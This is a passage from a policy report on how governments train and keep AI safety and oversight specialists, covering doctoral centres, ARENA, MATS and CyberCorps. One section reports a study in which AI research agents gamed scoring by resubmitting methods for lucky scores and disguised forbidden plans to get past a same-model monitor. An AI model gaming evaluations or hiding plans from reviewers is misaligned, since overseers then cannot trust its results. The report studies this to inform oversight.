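Students also do a group project and a hackathon with the centre's industrial partners, take training in ethics and responsible research, and can apply for internships. Industrial partners helped design the training so that the skills would be valuable to industry, according to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*. The syllabus also covers regulation, but companies seem to have had more influence on the programme than regulators. King's College London has since started a broader doctoral programme with its law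 school and digital humanities department, and lists policy among the careers it prepares students for.

When King's announced the centre, it planned to take about 65 students in five yearly cohorts (King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019)). The centre's website lists 11 students in the 2019 cohort, and an Imperial research group names one not on that list (SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2019)), so the cohort had at least 12. Another 11 joined in 2020, 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. The 2021 figure is missing, but the centre would have reached its planned total with only eight students that year.

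Students take years to finish after they join. By March 2026 the centre listed ten people who had passed their final examination, seven of them from the 2019 cohort. One of those seven has a thesis dated 2023, four have 2024 and two have 2025. So about six years after starting, seven of at least 12 students in that cohort had finished. The others may still be writing or may have left, and the list may be incomplete.

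According to WISE CDT's *Completion Rates*, 19 students (22.6%) withdrew from its water engineering programme, 15 of them for jobs. An AI student who leaves for a job in the second year also lowers a centre's completion rate, but the country keeps the specialist, who could be working for an oversight body.

The Safe and Trusted AI centre does not appear to have published an evaluation of its results, but older centres in other fields have been reviewed. Times Higher Education's *UK research council 'misleading' on quality of doctoral training* (2018) reported that fewer than half of the engineering research council's 115 centres were rated "good" in a mid-term review, and that critics accused the council of misleading universities about this. The council, EPSRC, began another review of its doctoral funding in autumn 2025 and has promised an action plan.

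### Cost and output compared

The 2019 announcement was part of a £100 million UKRI investment. If all of that money went to the 16 centres and each trained 65 students, the public cost was about £96,000 per student. At the water centre's completion rate, it would be about £124,000 per graduate, excluding any money from universities and companies. This rough estimate is plausible because the engineering council's earlier centres had £942 million from all sources for just over 7,000 students, or at most £135,000 each.

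| | AI Accelerator | AI Singapore apprenticeship | Safe and Trusted AI doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Data scientist already in the civil service | Singaporean who passes a technical test and an interview | Graduate, often with a master's degree |
| Length | 24 days over 12 weeks | 9 months | 4 years of funding, often longer to finish |
| Content | Building AI applications | Teaching, then a real project | Original research, with classes in symbolic AI and ethics |
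| Cost per person | About £4,100, plus staff time | Unknown | Roughly £96,000 in public money |
| Output | 49 in the first year | Over 400 since 2018 | 10 by March 2026 |
| Destination | Home department at first, then unknown | AI jobs or AI Singapore, according to the ministry | Unknown |

The Accelerator's price covers training for someone the government already employs, while a doctorate's price covers both the training of a new researcher and four years of research. Doctoral students also have to defend a thesis before examiners, which is better evidence of learning than finishing a 24-day course.

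On these assumptions, the 16 centres together could produce about 800 graduates. That would be large compared with McAleese's estimate of 1,100 people working on AI safety and governance worldwide, but many centres apply AI to fields such as medicine, and their graduates may never work on safety.

### Why new specialists arrive late

Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) describes how long training times can lead to alternating surpluses and shortages of graduates. Students who choose engineering because it pays well this year look for jobs four years later, along with everyone else who reacted to the same salaries. Employers then have more graduates than they want at that pay, so starting salaries fall. Lower salaries put off the next students, so four years later there are too few graduates and pay rises again. On a graph of pay against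 the number of graduates, this cycle looks like a cobweb.

A simplified version needs two equations:

new graduates this year = *m* + *s* × (pay four years ago)

graduates whom employers want this year = *n* − *d* × (pay this year)

Here *m* and *n* are fixed numbers, *s* is how many more students an extra pound of pay attracts, and *d* is how many fewer graduates employers want when pay goes up by a pound. If pay adjusts until the two sides match, then

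(pay this year − long-run pay) = −(*s*/*d*) × (pay four years ago − long-run pay)

The minus sign makes pay swing above and below its long-run level. If *s* is half of *d* and pay in 2026 is £10,000 above that level, it will be £5,000 below in 2030 and £2,500 above in 2034. The swings shrink because *s* is smaller than *d*, and they would grow if *s* were larger than *d*. In Arrow and Capron's account the shortage persists because pay reacts slowly, whereas in Freeman's pay reacts at once but people arrive late.

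The model assumes that students take today's pay as a guide to future pay. Students who expect a glut will choose another field, which makes the swings smaller. The model also assumes that demand stops growing at some point. If employers want more AI specialists every year for a decade, even a very large class will find jobs.

Doctoral centres differ from Freeman's engineering schools because the funder fixes the number of places. High salaries cannot enlarge a cohort funded for only 12 students, although they can tempt some of them to leave early. But ministers can repeat the mistake of Freeman's students by funding new places in response to this year's shortage.

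The delay also affects what people learn. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, UKRI asked the centres how the need for AI skills might change over the next 5, 10 and 15 years. The AI Security Institute opened in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, so nobody planning a doctoral centre in 2019 could have designed it around the institute's vacancies.

An oversight body can sometimes benefit when trained specialists arrive late. If private pay falls when a large class graduates, a regulator's fixed pay scale becomes more competitive, but the regulator can use this advantage only if it has money for posts that year.

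### A centre announced in 2026

If the government announced a new doctoral centre in AI evaluation in November 2026, it would open in autumn 2027 on the University of York's timetable. York announced a centre for the safety of autonomous systems in 2023 and planned its first cohort for the 2024–25 academic year. UKRI's deadline for full proposals in that round was July 2023. The previous round was faster, and the Safe and Trusted AI centre took its first students seven months after its announcement. UKRI has £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, which could fund a new centre.

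The first students' funding would end in autumn 2031. If they finished as quickly as the 2019 cohort at King's and Imperial, about one in 12 would have a doctorate by the end of 2031, five in 12 by the end of 2032 and seven in 12 by the end of 2033. Geospatial AI CDT's *What is a CDT?* describes five intakes as standard. On that pattern, the last group would start in 2031 and its funding would end in 2035.

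The new centre would therefore produce no graduates before 2030, the government's target date for doubling the share of digital staff in the civil service. Students could help earlier through internships or by publishing their research, but they would not be available as permanent staff. An apprenticeship on Singapore's timetable could open for applications in November 2026 and have graduates by March 2028. The Accelerator was faster still. The Cabinet Office awarded the contract in February 2025, and the first 24 people had finished by mid-July.

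Oversight bodies that need experts sooner than training programmes can produce them have to recruit people who are already trained. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2026) credits a specialist recruiting team inside government with building the AI Security Institute up to more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By March 2026, the Safe and Trusted AI doctoral centre had listed ten doctorates in seven years.

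### Where the graduates go

The Safe and Trusted AI centre does not seem to have published a list or count of its graduates' employers. One of its students, Richard Willis, took a postdoctoral post in 2025 on a project that the AI Security Institute funds. His case shows that a doctorate can lead to oversight research, and that a government can pay for such research without hiring the researcher as an official, but one case cannot show how common this is.

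Some other centres publish more about where their graduates go. The University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations* reports that, as of autumn 2025, 42% of graduates from a biomedical AI centre were in industry, 42% in universities, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. Those percentages fit a group of 19 people, with one in healthcare. There is no category for government or regulators. Bath's centre for accountable and transparent AI, ART-AI, reports successful careers in industry and academia but gives no numbers in that statement.

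Without data on where the Safe and Trusted AI centre's graduates go to work, it is unclear whether the centre has supplied any oversight body with permanent staff, or whether a second centre, better public pay or more funded posts would help most. Missing figures for the Accelerator and Singapore make their results similarly hard to judge. None of the three programmes seems to have compared its graduates with similar people who did not take part. Someone who passes AI Singapore's technical test, for example, might well have found an AI job without the apprenticeship.

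The missing figures are also needed to work out the cost of each specialist. If UKRI divided the money equally, each centre in the 2019 round received about £6.25 million. If ten of a centre's graduates joined regulators, the public paid £625,000 for each of them, leaving aside the value of the research and of the graduates who went elsewhere. If only one did, the public paid £6.25 million, and hiring an experienced specialist at a private-sector salary for several years would have been much cheaper.

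## What does someone need to learn to work on AI safety or governance?

Job advertisements are the most direct record of what oversight bodies require of their staff. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute advertised for researchers, engineers and policy staff without asking for a particular degree for any of the roles.

### What the AI Security Institute asks for

The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable when a model can recognise a test or hide its reasoning. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed on 7 June 2026, the team asked scientists for hands-on research experience with large language models, such as evaluating them or fine-tuning them (training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples). Scientists also had to write research code, draft short proposals, drop unproductive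 questions early and find flaws in other people's safety claims.

Engineers needed experience working with language models at scale and the ability to write Python code good enough for others to use daily and build systems that let researchers run experiments quickly. Both groups had to show the institute good work, such as papers or blog posts. They also had to be able to direct AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and check the quality of the agents' work.

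Some technical posts are open to people with more ordinary careers. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement, for the team that studies AI's effects on society, required Python, experience in data engineering, machine learning or web development, and enough knowledge to follow recent research papers. It describes one project in which several people and AI systems talk to each other and play a game, and a good web developer could build much of the software for it.

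Policy posts have the loosest requirements. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* gets research projects through ethical and legal approval, arranges contracts with outside researchers and drafts reports for officials. Candidates don't need to be researchers, but they must be able to follow what a study is doing and why. The only requirement the institute calls essential is wanting to reduce the risks of frontier AI. The more senior *Strategy Lead* briefs ministers, and candidates must show that they can grasp technical material quickly. An older advertisement, for a *Research Scientist* on the institute's Strategic Awareness team, describes a role between policy and technical research. The post required broad knowledge of frontier AI and depth in one subject or method, such as forecasting.

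The AI Security Institute tests these skills itself. According to its *Careers* page, technical candidates take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test at home, and have two to four interviews. A certificate therefore matters less than a candidate's skills and published work. Some of the criteria in job advertisements are preferences rather than requirements, though, and the Model Transparency team encouraged people who were unsure about the criteria to apply anyway. Other employers may also need different skills. A medical device regulator, for example, may want clinicians more than people who can fine-tune a model.

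### Five weeks of coding

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London course for people who want to do technical AI safety work. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. The eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

The first week is optional and covers neural networks and PyTorch. The second covers interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers. Participants spend the third week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth on evaluations. In the last week they do their own project and get careers advice.

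A typical day starts with a lecture, after which participants work through coding exercises in pairs and call a teaching assistant when they get stuck. On some evenings, a researcher from an organisation such as Google DeepMind gives a talk. On one day, participants build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

The evaluations week is the closest to an oversight body's work. Participants decide what threat a test should address, use a language model to generate test questions, and build agents and tests with Inspect, the AI Security Institute's software library. The institute mentions Inspect, among other tools, in its advertisement for scientists, so this part of the course matches the job unusually well.

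Participants in ARENA's eighth course were less impressed by the evaluations week than by the others. According to ARENA's report, only one of the 26 people who finished chose it as their favourite part. They estimated that they could have learned its content on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

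Those complaints are about judging test results, which is harder to learn than running the tests. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts, and a newer version does so in 5 of 20. Anyone who knows Inspect can produce those numbers, but an evaluator also has to know that the difference could easily be chance. A learner can pick up the software in about a week, but learning to judge results takes practice on tests that went wrong, and a single week leaves little time for that.

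### Research with a mentor

ARENA's exercises mostly have known answers, whereas fellows at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a research fellowship, work on open questions. MATS's *Winter 2026* page describes a full-time programme of 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows carry out a research project planned with one or more mentors and attend workshops, talks and office hours. Mentors give them more independence as the programme goes on, and the strongest fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

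A MATS fellowship is closer than any course to what the Model Transparency team wanted from scientists, because fellows have to choose a question, propose a method, defend the result and often publish it. The team listed MATS or similar training as a useful sign in a candidate, but not a requirement. The fellowship has seven tracks, including policy and governance, so it also trains people for work that involves little coding.

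A MATS fellowship costs much more to run than a set of online lessons. In the winter 2027 cohort, fellows receive $6,400 a month to live on, and those on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, according to the call for applications. The programme also covers housing and meals.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026 and about 120, or one in 18, received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application and mentor data from five cohorts. A language model did the first screening. According to the current MATS admissions page, applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those on the empirical track may then take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors rank the remaining applicants, often after interviews and further tests.

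ARENA is about as selective. Its eighth course received 571 applications and admitted 27 people. The course report lists 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, so about 5–6% of applicants received one. Of the 26 people who finished, twelve had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

### Teaching governance

Governance courses have to combine subjects that universities usually teach separately. In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) criticise a pattern that other researchers call "Build, Assess, Govern", in which engineering students learn to build systems, social scientists study the effects, law students learn the rules, and the groups hardly meet. They propose a university curriculum that teaches ethics, law and policy in the same course as the technical material.

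In the course that Weuts and colleagues describe, students first learn the main types of AI and the stages of a system's life, from setting its goal and gathering data to monitoring it after release. The course then sorts failures by cause. A system can fail because its data are flawed, its designers specified the wrong goal, what it learned does not carry over to new situations, people use it badly, or nobody supervises it properly. Weuts and colleagues draw on European, Chinese and international rules and recommend teaching through case studies, workshops and projects.

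Sorting failures by cause helps an inspector because each cause points to different evidence. If a hospital's triage system ranks some patients too low, a class could ask whether the training data left those patients out, whether the designers told the system to minimise cost instead of harm, or whether nurses had stopped questioning its rankings. An inspector would request the data records in the first case, the design documents in the second and the staff's working logs in the third.

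BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, offers a shorter route through online courses on AI safety and governance. Participants do set readings in their own time, then discuss them in a small group with a facilitator. This format suits people with jobs and gives them practice in arguing about policy, but less practice in the administrative work that fills much of an adviser's week, such as getting a study through ethical approval.

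Weuts and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks solid evidence on the effects of different ways of teaching governance. Employers' tests do not show which way works best either, since the AI Security Institute chooses its advisers for aptitudes that people can acquire in almost any profession.

### Outcome figures and strict selection

MATS and ARENA publish more about their results than the public programmes do, but both rely mainly on participants' self-reports. ARENA asked its 26 participants to rate their own skills before and after the course. Their average rating for evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and for reinforcement learning from 3.0 to 6.0. Participants estimated that learning everything alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

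At the end of the course, six of the 26 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course. ARENA calls the career outcomes "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", but those two hiring processes are the best evidence that the course changed anyone's career, and neither had yet led to a job.

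MATS says on its home page that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier call for applicants put the share at about 80%, and neither page explains how MATS calculated its number. The MATS alumni survey of late 2025 had 123 respondents, and according to its unsigned analysis, successful alumni were the most likely to answer. The results table implies that about 95% of respondents were at an AI safety organisation and about 80% at a frontier AI company, so the two groups must overlap heavily. The text beneath the table, however, gives 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations. None of these figures is reliable enough to compare with another programme's.

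Low response rates make such figures even less certain. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that MATS published an alumni survey with a 46% response rate and no comparison group. If, for example, 80% of respondents to such a survey worked in AI safety, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on how many non-respondents did.

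Even a perfect survey would leave the larger problem of selection. A programme that accepts one applicant in 18 picks people who would probably have done well without it. If researchers compare fellows with rejected applicants, the difference they find has two parts:

gap between fellows and rejected applicants = what the programme changed + the head start of the people it chose

A fellowship might find that 75% of its fellows work in AI safety two years later, compared with 25% of rejected applicants. If 65% of the fellows would have done so anyway, the fellowship accounts for 10 points of the 50-percentage-point gap and admissions for the other 40. Stricter admissions would raise the published figure even if the teaching did not improve.

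Of the scholars MATS surveyed in the winter of 2023–24, 24% said that if they had not joined the programme, they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% that they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. People could give several answers, so the two groups may overlap. In the October 2024 MATS alumni analysis, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These are respondents' guesses, but they suggest that MATS often speeds up careers that were already heading towards safety.

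A better test is possible because admission to MATS depends partly on luck. According to the unsigned selection analysis, a standard coding test was a fair predictor of admission. A randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The test may still be good at keeping out weak applicants, since mentors rate only people who were admitted. But everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

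If selectors cannot reliably rank strong applicants, a programme would lose little by choosing among the borderline ones by lottery, and it could then compare the later careers of winners and losers. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. With 60 winners and 60 losers, a difference in later careers would have to reach about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the programme would need to pool several cohorts. According to the forum post, Chris Clay, who compiled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, asked in January 2024 for someone to find out how many people would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. As far as the post's author could tell, nobody had done so.

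### Are mentors the limit?

A government that wanted more people with these skills could pay for more training places. Applications to ARENA rose from about 370 for its seventh course to 571 for its eighth, while the number of participants fell slightly, so a lack of applicants was plainly not the limit. Money could also fix some of the participants' complaints. Four found the shared office too crowded, and around ten raised problems with the lectures, mostly that they went too fast.

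Supervised research may be harder to expand than lectures, because a mentor has to read each fellow's results separately. Mentors need to be experienced researchers, whom companies and oversight bodies also want. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its *Summer 2026* page lists the AI Security Institute among the groups that host fellows. Mentoring takes the institute's researchers away from testing models, but it also lets the institute see a possible recruit at work for three months.

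The MATS waiting list supports the idea that mentors are scarce, because it consisted of people whom mentors had ranked but could not take. Scholars in the winter of 2023–24 also told MATS that a lack of mentorship was among the career obstacles that had shrunk most during the programme, which suggests that they could not easily find mentors elsewhere.

The mentor numbers are more ambiguous. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 scholars that winter and 100 for 120 fellows in summer 2026, so mentor numbers grew fivefold while fellow numbers nearly doubled. Each mentor may now have time for only about one fellow, in which case growth depends on finding many more mentors. But a programme that added 80 mentors in two and a half years is unlikely to have been very short of them, and money or housing may have limited its growth instead. The same scholars said that funding had become a bigger obstacle to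 their careers by the end of the programme, and over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle.

MATS has since moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity. If the same mentors return for each cohort, the number of fellows could approach 360 a year without any new mentors. If mentors take part only once a year, the extra cohorts will need more of them. To settle this, MATS would have to ask its mentors how many fellows they would take if funding were unlimited.

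### When AI systems do the engineering

Both programmes teach skills that AI systems are acquiring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three work. They asked the agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

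For each fault, four agents first reviewed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The score for each test was

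share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

so a method that raised a model's honesty score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. A method that failed to improve even one test therefore scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

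The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

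The contest favoured the agents because they could try a method, see the score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and choosing the best score selects for luck as well as good methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. In a second experiment, which is more informative about training, they gave agents a researcher's idea as a starting point in 30 runs. The agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

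People still had to decide which faults mattered, choose or build the tests, check that the tests were sound and set the rules. The choice of tests was crucial because agents that optimised for only one test did not find fixes that worked more generally. Chen and colleagues also expect people to refine the methods that agents find. Agents have nothing to optimise for when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it, and the experiment did not cover research whose results are hard to judge.

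Someone also has to watch the agents. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitor checking for cheating ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may have missed the same things they overlooked, and the true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the tests.

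Proposing training methods therefore seems likely to become a less valuable skill for faults that people can already measure. Designing the measurements, which oversight bodies do, should become more valuable. The AI Security Institute's requirement that scientists and engineers can direct AI agents and verify their work is consistent with this shift. ARENA's participants seem to have noticed it too, because working with coding agents was among the subjects they most often asked the course to add.

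Dropping programming altogether would be a mistake. Spotting an agent that has slipped test data into its training set means reading its code, which is hard for someone who has never trained a model. Building GPT-2 by hand is now useful for much the same reason as learning arithmetic before using a calculator. How much programming someone needs to check agents' work well is unknown, but ARENA could find out by giving its participants agent-written code with planted errors before and after the course.

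### What public courses leave out

The publicly run programmes cover ordinary engineering best. A graduate of the British AI Accelerator who already writes good Python could be a plausible candidate for the institute's societal impacts post. The same graduate would probably struggle in selection for the Model Transparency team, which looks for candidates whose research on language models the institute can read. Doctoral centres produce graduates with such research, but slowly.

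Evaluation design is the most serious gap. Neither the free courses nor the AI Accelerator seems to teach it, and even ARENA spends only a week on it. Public courses may not yet cover directing and checking AI agents, which is a newer requirement. A short, cheap course cannot provide experience with large models, because that takes a computing budget like those at MATS.

Public courses for officials concentrate on using AI tools, but the institute's governance advisers have to understand a study of a frontier model and explain it to people who will not read it. A course based on the failure types that Weuts and colleagues describe would prepare them better, especially if policy staff and engineers took it together.

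The evaluation gap may be the cheapest to narrow. Inspect is the government's own software, and the AI Accelerator's graduates already know most of the programming that ARENA's evaluations week requires. A further week or two on designing tests, with exercises in which the obvious interpretation of a result is wrong, would cost little compared with a doctorate. But experienced evaluators would need to write and mark the exercises, and most of those in government work at the institute.

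## Do people trained at public expense join government and stay?

A course could teach evaluation design very well and still leave oversight bodies short of staff if all its graduates took jobs at AI companies. Economists have long had an explanation for why publicly trained people take private-sector jobs, and the United States has run a scholarship meant to prevent this for 25 years.

### General and specific skills

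The economist Gary Becker set out the explanation in *Human Capital* (1964), which distinguishes general skills from specific ones. General skills, such as writing Python or testing a language model, are useful to many employers. Specific skills, such as knowing how one's own regulator opens an investigation, raise a worker's output only at the organisation that taught them.

In Becker's model, employers compete for staff, so someone with a general skill earns whatever it is worth elsewhere. An employer that had paid for the teaching would have to match that wage or lose the person, and would get nothing back either way. Trainees therefore pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn:

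pay during general training = value of the trainee's work − cost of the training

If a trainee evaluator does work worth £45,000 in a year and the training costs £15,000, the employer offers a salary of £30,000. Skills specific to one employer don't attract better offers from other organisations, so that employer can afford to share the cost of teaching them.

When a government funds general training, meaning training useful to many employers, it bears the cost while the trainee keeps the benefit. Becker's example was the American armed forces, where people whose military training had civilian uses were less likely to re-enlist. Most of the skills in the AI Security Institute's job advertisements are general. For example, AI companies also want people who can design evaluations, because they test their own models.

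Real labour markets are less competitive than Becker assumed. Changing jobs is difficult, employers can't easily judge a stranger's ability, and some people prefer public work to a higher salary. In the 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used such frictions to explain why many firms do pay for general training. Public bodies depend on the same frictions to keep their specialists. A service obligation, which is a contract to work for government for a set time in return for paid training, adds another.

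### How many staff a programme sustains

A simple formula gives the number of public staff that a training programme can keep in post:

staff sustained = places a year × completion rate × share entering public bodies × average years of service

Suppose a training programme has 100 places a year, 80% of students finish, 30% of those join public bodies, and they stay for three years on average. Then 24 people join each year, and the programme sustains 24 × 3 = 72 staff. The number of staff it sustains cannot exceed the number of funded posts.

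Doubling the places to 200 or doubling the average service to six years raises the total to 144. Longer service needs no extra teaching and can also work sooner. If the present staff stop leaving after three years, the total immediately starts to grow by 24 a year, whereas a bigger course adds nobody until its first large class graduates.

If public bodies have only 40 funded posts, neither change adds any staff. The original programme can already supply 72 people, so the other 32 have to work elsewhere. Only funding for more posts would increase the number of staff, up to 72.

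The four factors also affect one another. A six-year service obligation might put people off public work. If it cut the share entering public bodies from 30% to 20%, the programme would sustain 96 staff instead of 144.

### The terms of CyberCorps

CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service is the best test of whether people trained at public expense join government and stay, although it was designed for cybersecurity and only recently added AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, runs it with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. The scheme enrolled its first 31 students in 2001 and had enrolled 6,146 by October 2025, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026).

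Students receive tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, they must work in a government cybersecurity job, or in certain related organisations, for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They have 18 months after graduating to start and five years to finish. Agencies can hire them without the usual competition, which removes one obstacle to joining government.

Graduates who do not complete their service must repay the money, or the government turns it into a loan with interest from the date of the award. Repayment puts a price on leaving. Ignoring interest, a graduate gains financially by breaking the agreement when

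years of service left × yearly pay gap > amount to repay

If someone would owe $150,000 for leaving government with three years left to serve, a company would have to offer over $50,000 a year more than the government to make up for the debt. AI companies might well do so, and a recruiter could also pay off the debt directly. However, few CyberCorps graduates have chosen to leave and repay. Of the 4,959 whose cases NSF counts as settled, it lists 170 (3.4%) as in repayment. The penalty may have deterred the others, but universities also choose students partly for their commitment to public service, so many might have served without it.

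### Where the graduates went

NSF reports that 95.3% of graduates found a qualifying job, but that figure leaves out graduates who are still looking. Including the 410 listed in the total row of the report's table lowers the rate to about 88%. The table's yearly rows add up to only 210, which would give 91%, but 410 fits better with the 5,341 graduates that NSF reports elsewhere.

Of the graduates who found a job, 81% did so within six months. By law, at least 70% of recipients should go to federal executive agencies. Since 2001, about 64% of all placements have been in federal departments and other agencies, including Congress and the courts, or 74% if the Energy Department's national laboratories are counted. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, was still examining whether the law allowed scholars to serve in federally funded research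 centres like these laboratories.

The National Security Agency has hired 846 graduates, far more than any other employer. Regulators have hired very few. The same list has 12 at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, four at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and two at the Food and Drug Administration, whose responsibilities include medical devices that use AI. The scheme never aimed to staff regulators, but its results show that a service obligation to government as a whole can leave particular oversight bodies with almost none of its graduates.

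The evidence on how long graduates stay is weaker. NSF's report relies on a survey of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier. Of these, 48% had spent less than three years in their first position and 15% more than five. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 3.2 years. That average probably understates their time in government, because the survey counts a move to another position with the same employer as leaving.

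The scheme enrolled about 470 students a year in 2023 and 2024. Around 97% of past students graduated, and about 56% of graduates went to federal agencies. At 3.2 years each, the scheme sustains roughly 820 federal staff in their first posts. AI oversight might need far fewer people, provided they worked in the right organisations.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) checked the scheme against 19 legal requirements. NSF and OPM fully met 13 and partly met the other six. Graduates were supposed to prove their employment every year, but OPM collected documents only at the beginning and end of their service.

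The auditors also concluded that nobody could say reliably how long graduates stayed in government jobs. OPM relied only on surveys, whose response rates ranged from 32% to 50% between 2014 and 2019. People who have left government may be less willing to answer, so the published averages could be too high. OPM had access to government-wide hiring data but had not used it, citing the data's limitations.

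By January 2026, NSF had adopted a risk management strategy, as GAO had recommended. OPM had also changed its student portal to record how long people stay in their first job, but it finished too late for NSF to include any results. More than three years after the audit, the scheme's central claim, that it retains people, was still based on a survey.

After interviewing the academics who run the scheme on campus, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested judging it by more than whether every recipient finds a placement. Besides retention, a useful measure would be how many graduates would have joined government without the scholarship, which would require a comparison group. Among supervisors, 72% told OPM's evaluators that the graduates were better employees than others in similar jobs, but this is little evidence of whether the scholarship changed their careers.

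### When the government stopped hiring

The limit on funded posts became a practical problem in 2025, when the Trump administration froze much federal hiring and began to shrink the workforce. From February, agencies including NASA and the health department cancelled job offers to CyberCorps students, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Some officials who had mentored them during internships lost their jobs or took payments to leave. The organisers cancelled the annual career fair, and NSF paused new enrolments that autumn.

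Agency recruiting showed signs of weakening before the freeze. At the career fair in January 2024, 835 students met 426 agency representatives. A year later, two weeks before the change of president, the number of students had risen to 946, while the number of representatives had fallen by a fifth, to 338.

Graduates still had 18 months to find a qualifying job, and work for a government contractor did not count. One student at Indiana University, who already owed more than $100,000 for an earlier degree, expected to owe another $150,000. The student told Nextgov/FCW, in a report carried by Route Fifty, that they never wanted to work for the government again. About 250 scholars organised privately to seek legal help and lobby Congress. CyberScoop also reported that many participants regretted signing up.

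In the programme's early years, the agreements released graduates if no federal post was available for them. Later terms moved the risk of finding no post from the government to the student. This punishes people for a failure they cannot control and may discourage good applicants, although it makes the obligation look stronger. A former White House official told Nextgov/FCW that professors could become reluctant to nominate students if they expected those students to end up in debt.

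During the government shutdown that autumn, OPM granted a "mass deferment" of the deadline. A spokesperson said that no scholars had yet entered repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. The spokesperson was presumably referring only to people caught by the freeze, since NSF's table lists 170 repayment cases from all years. MeriTalk also reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks, then offered CyberCorps students 100 internships and graduate posts. Even if all of these had gone to graduates, they would have covered only about a quarter of the 410 still looking.

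The Pentagon's scholarships had the same weakness. *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, May 2025) warned that a hiring freeze would send most of the scholarship programme's graduates to private companies. The Pentagon was budgeting over $100,000 a year for each scholarship, so losing someone after two years of study would waste at least $200,000 of public money.

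SMART, a larger Pentagon scheme, matches scholars with laboratories and other facilities that sponsor them and employ them as civilians after graduation. According to Black Engineer's *SMART Scholarship Program Marks 20 Years* (2026), the scheme made more than 650 awards in 2026 and has placed over 6,000 people since 2006. Choosing the employer at the start should spare scholars a job search at the end, and it would let a government direct them to a regulator that needs them. It cannot guarantee a post if the sponsor loses its budget or its permission to hire.

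People were still interested in public jobs after the cuts. In July 2026 the Pentagon closed applications for a cyber apprenticeship early because it had received more than 15,000 (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many applicants may have lacked the necessary skills, but the number suggests that the Pentagon was limited more by places than by candidates. An official promised more positions within weeks.

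### Adding AI to CyberCorps

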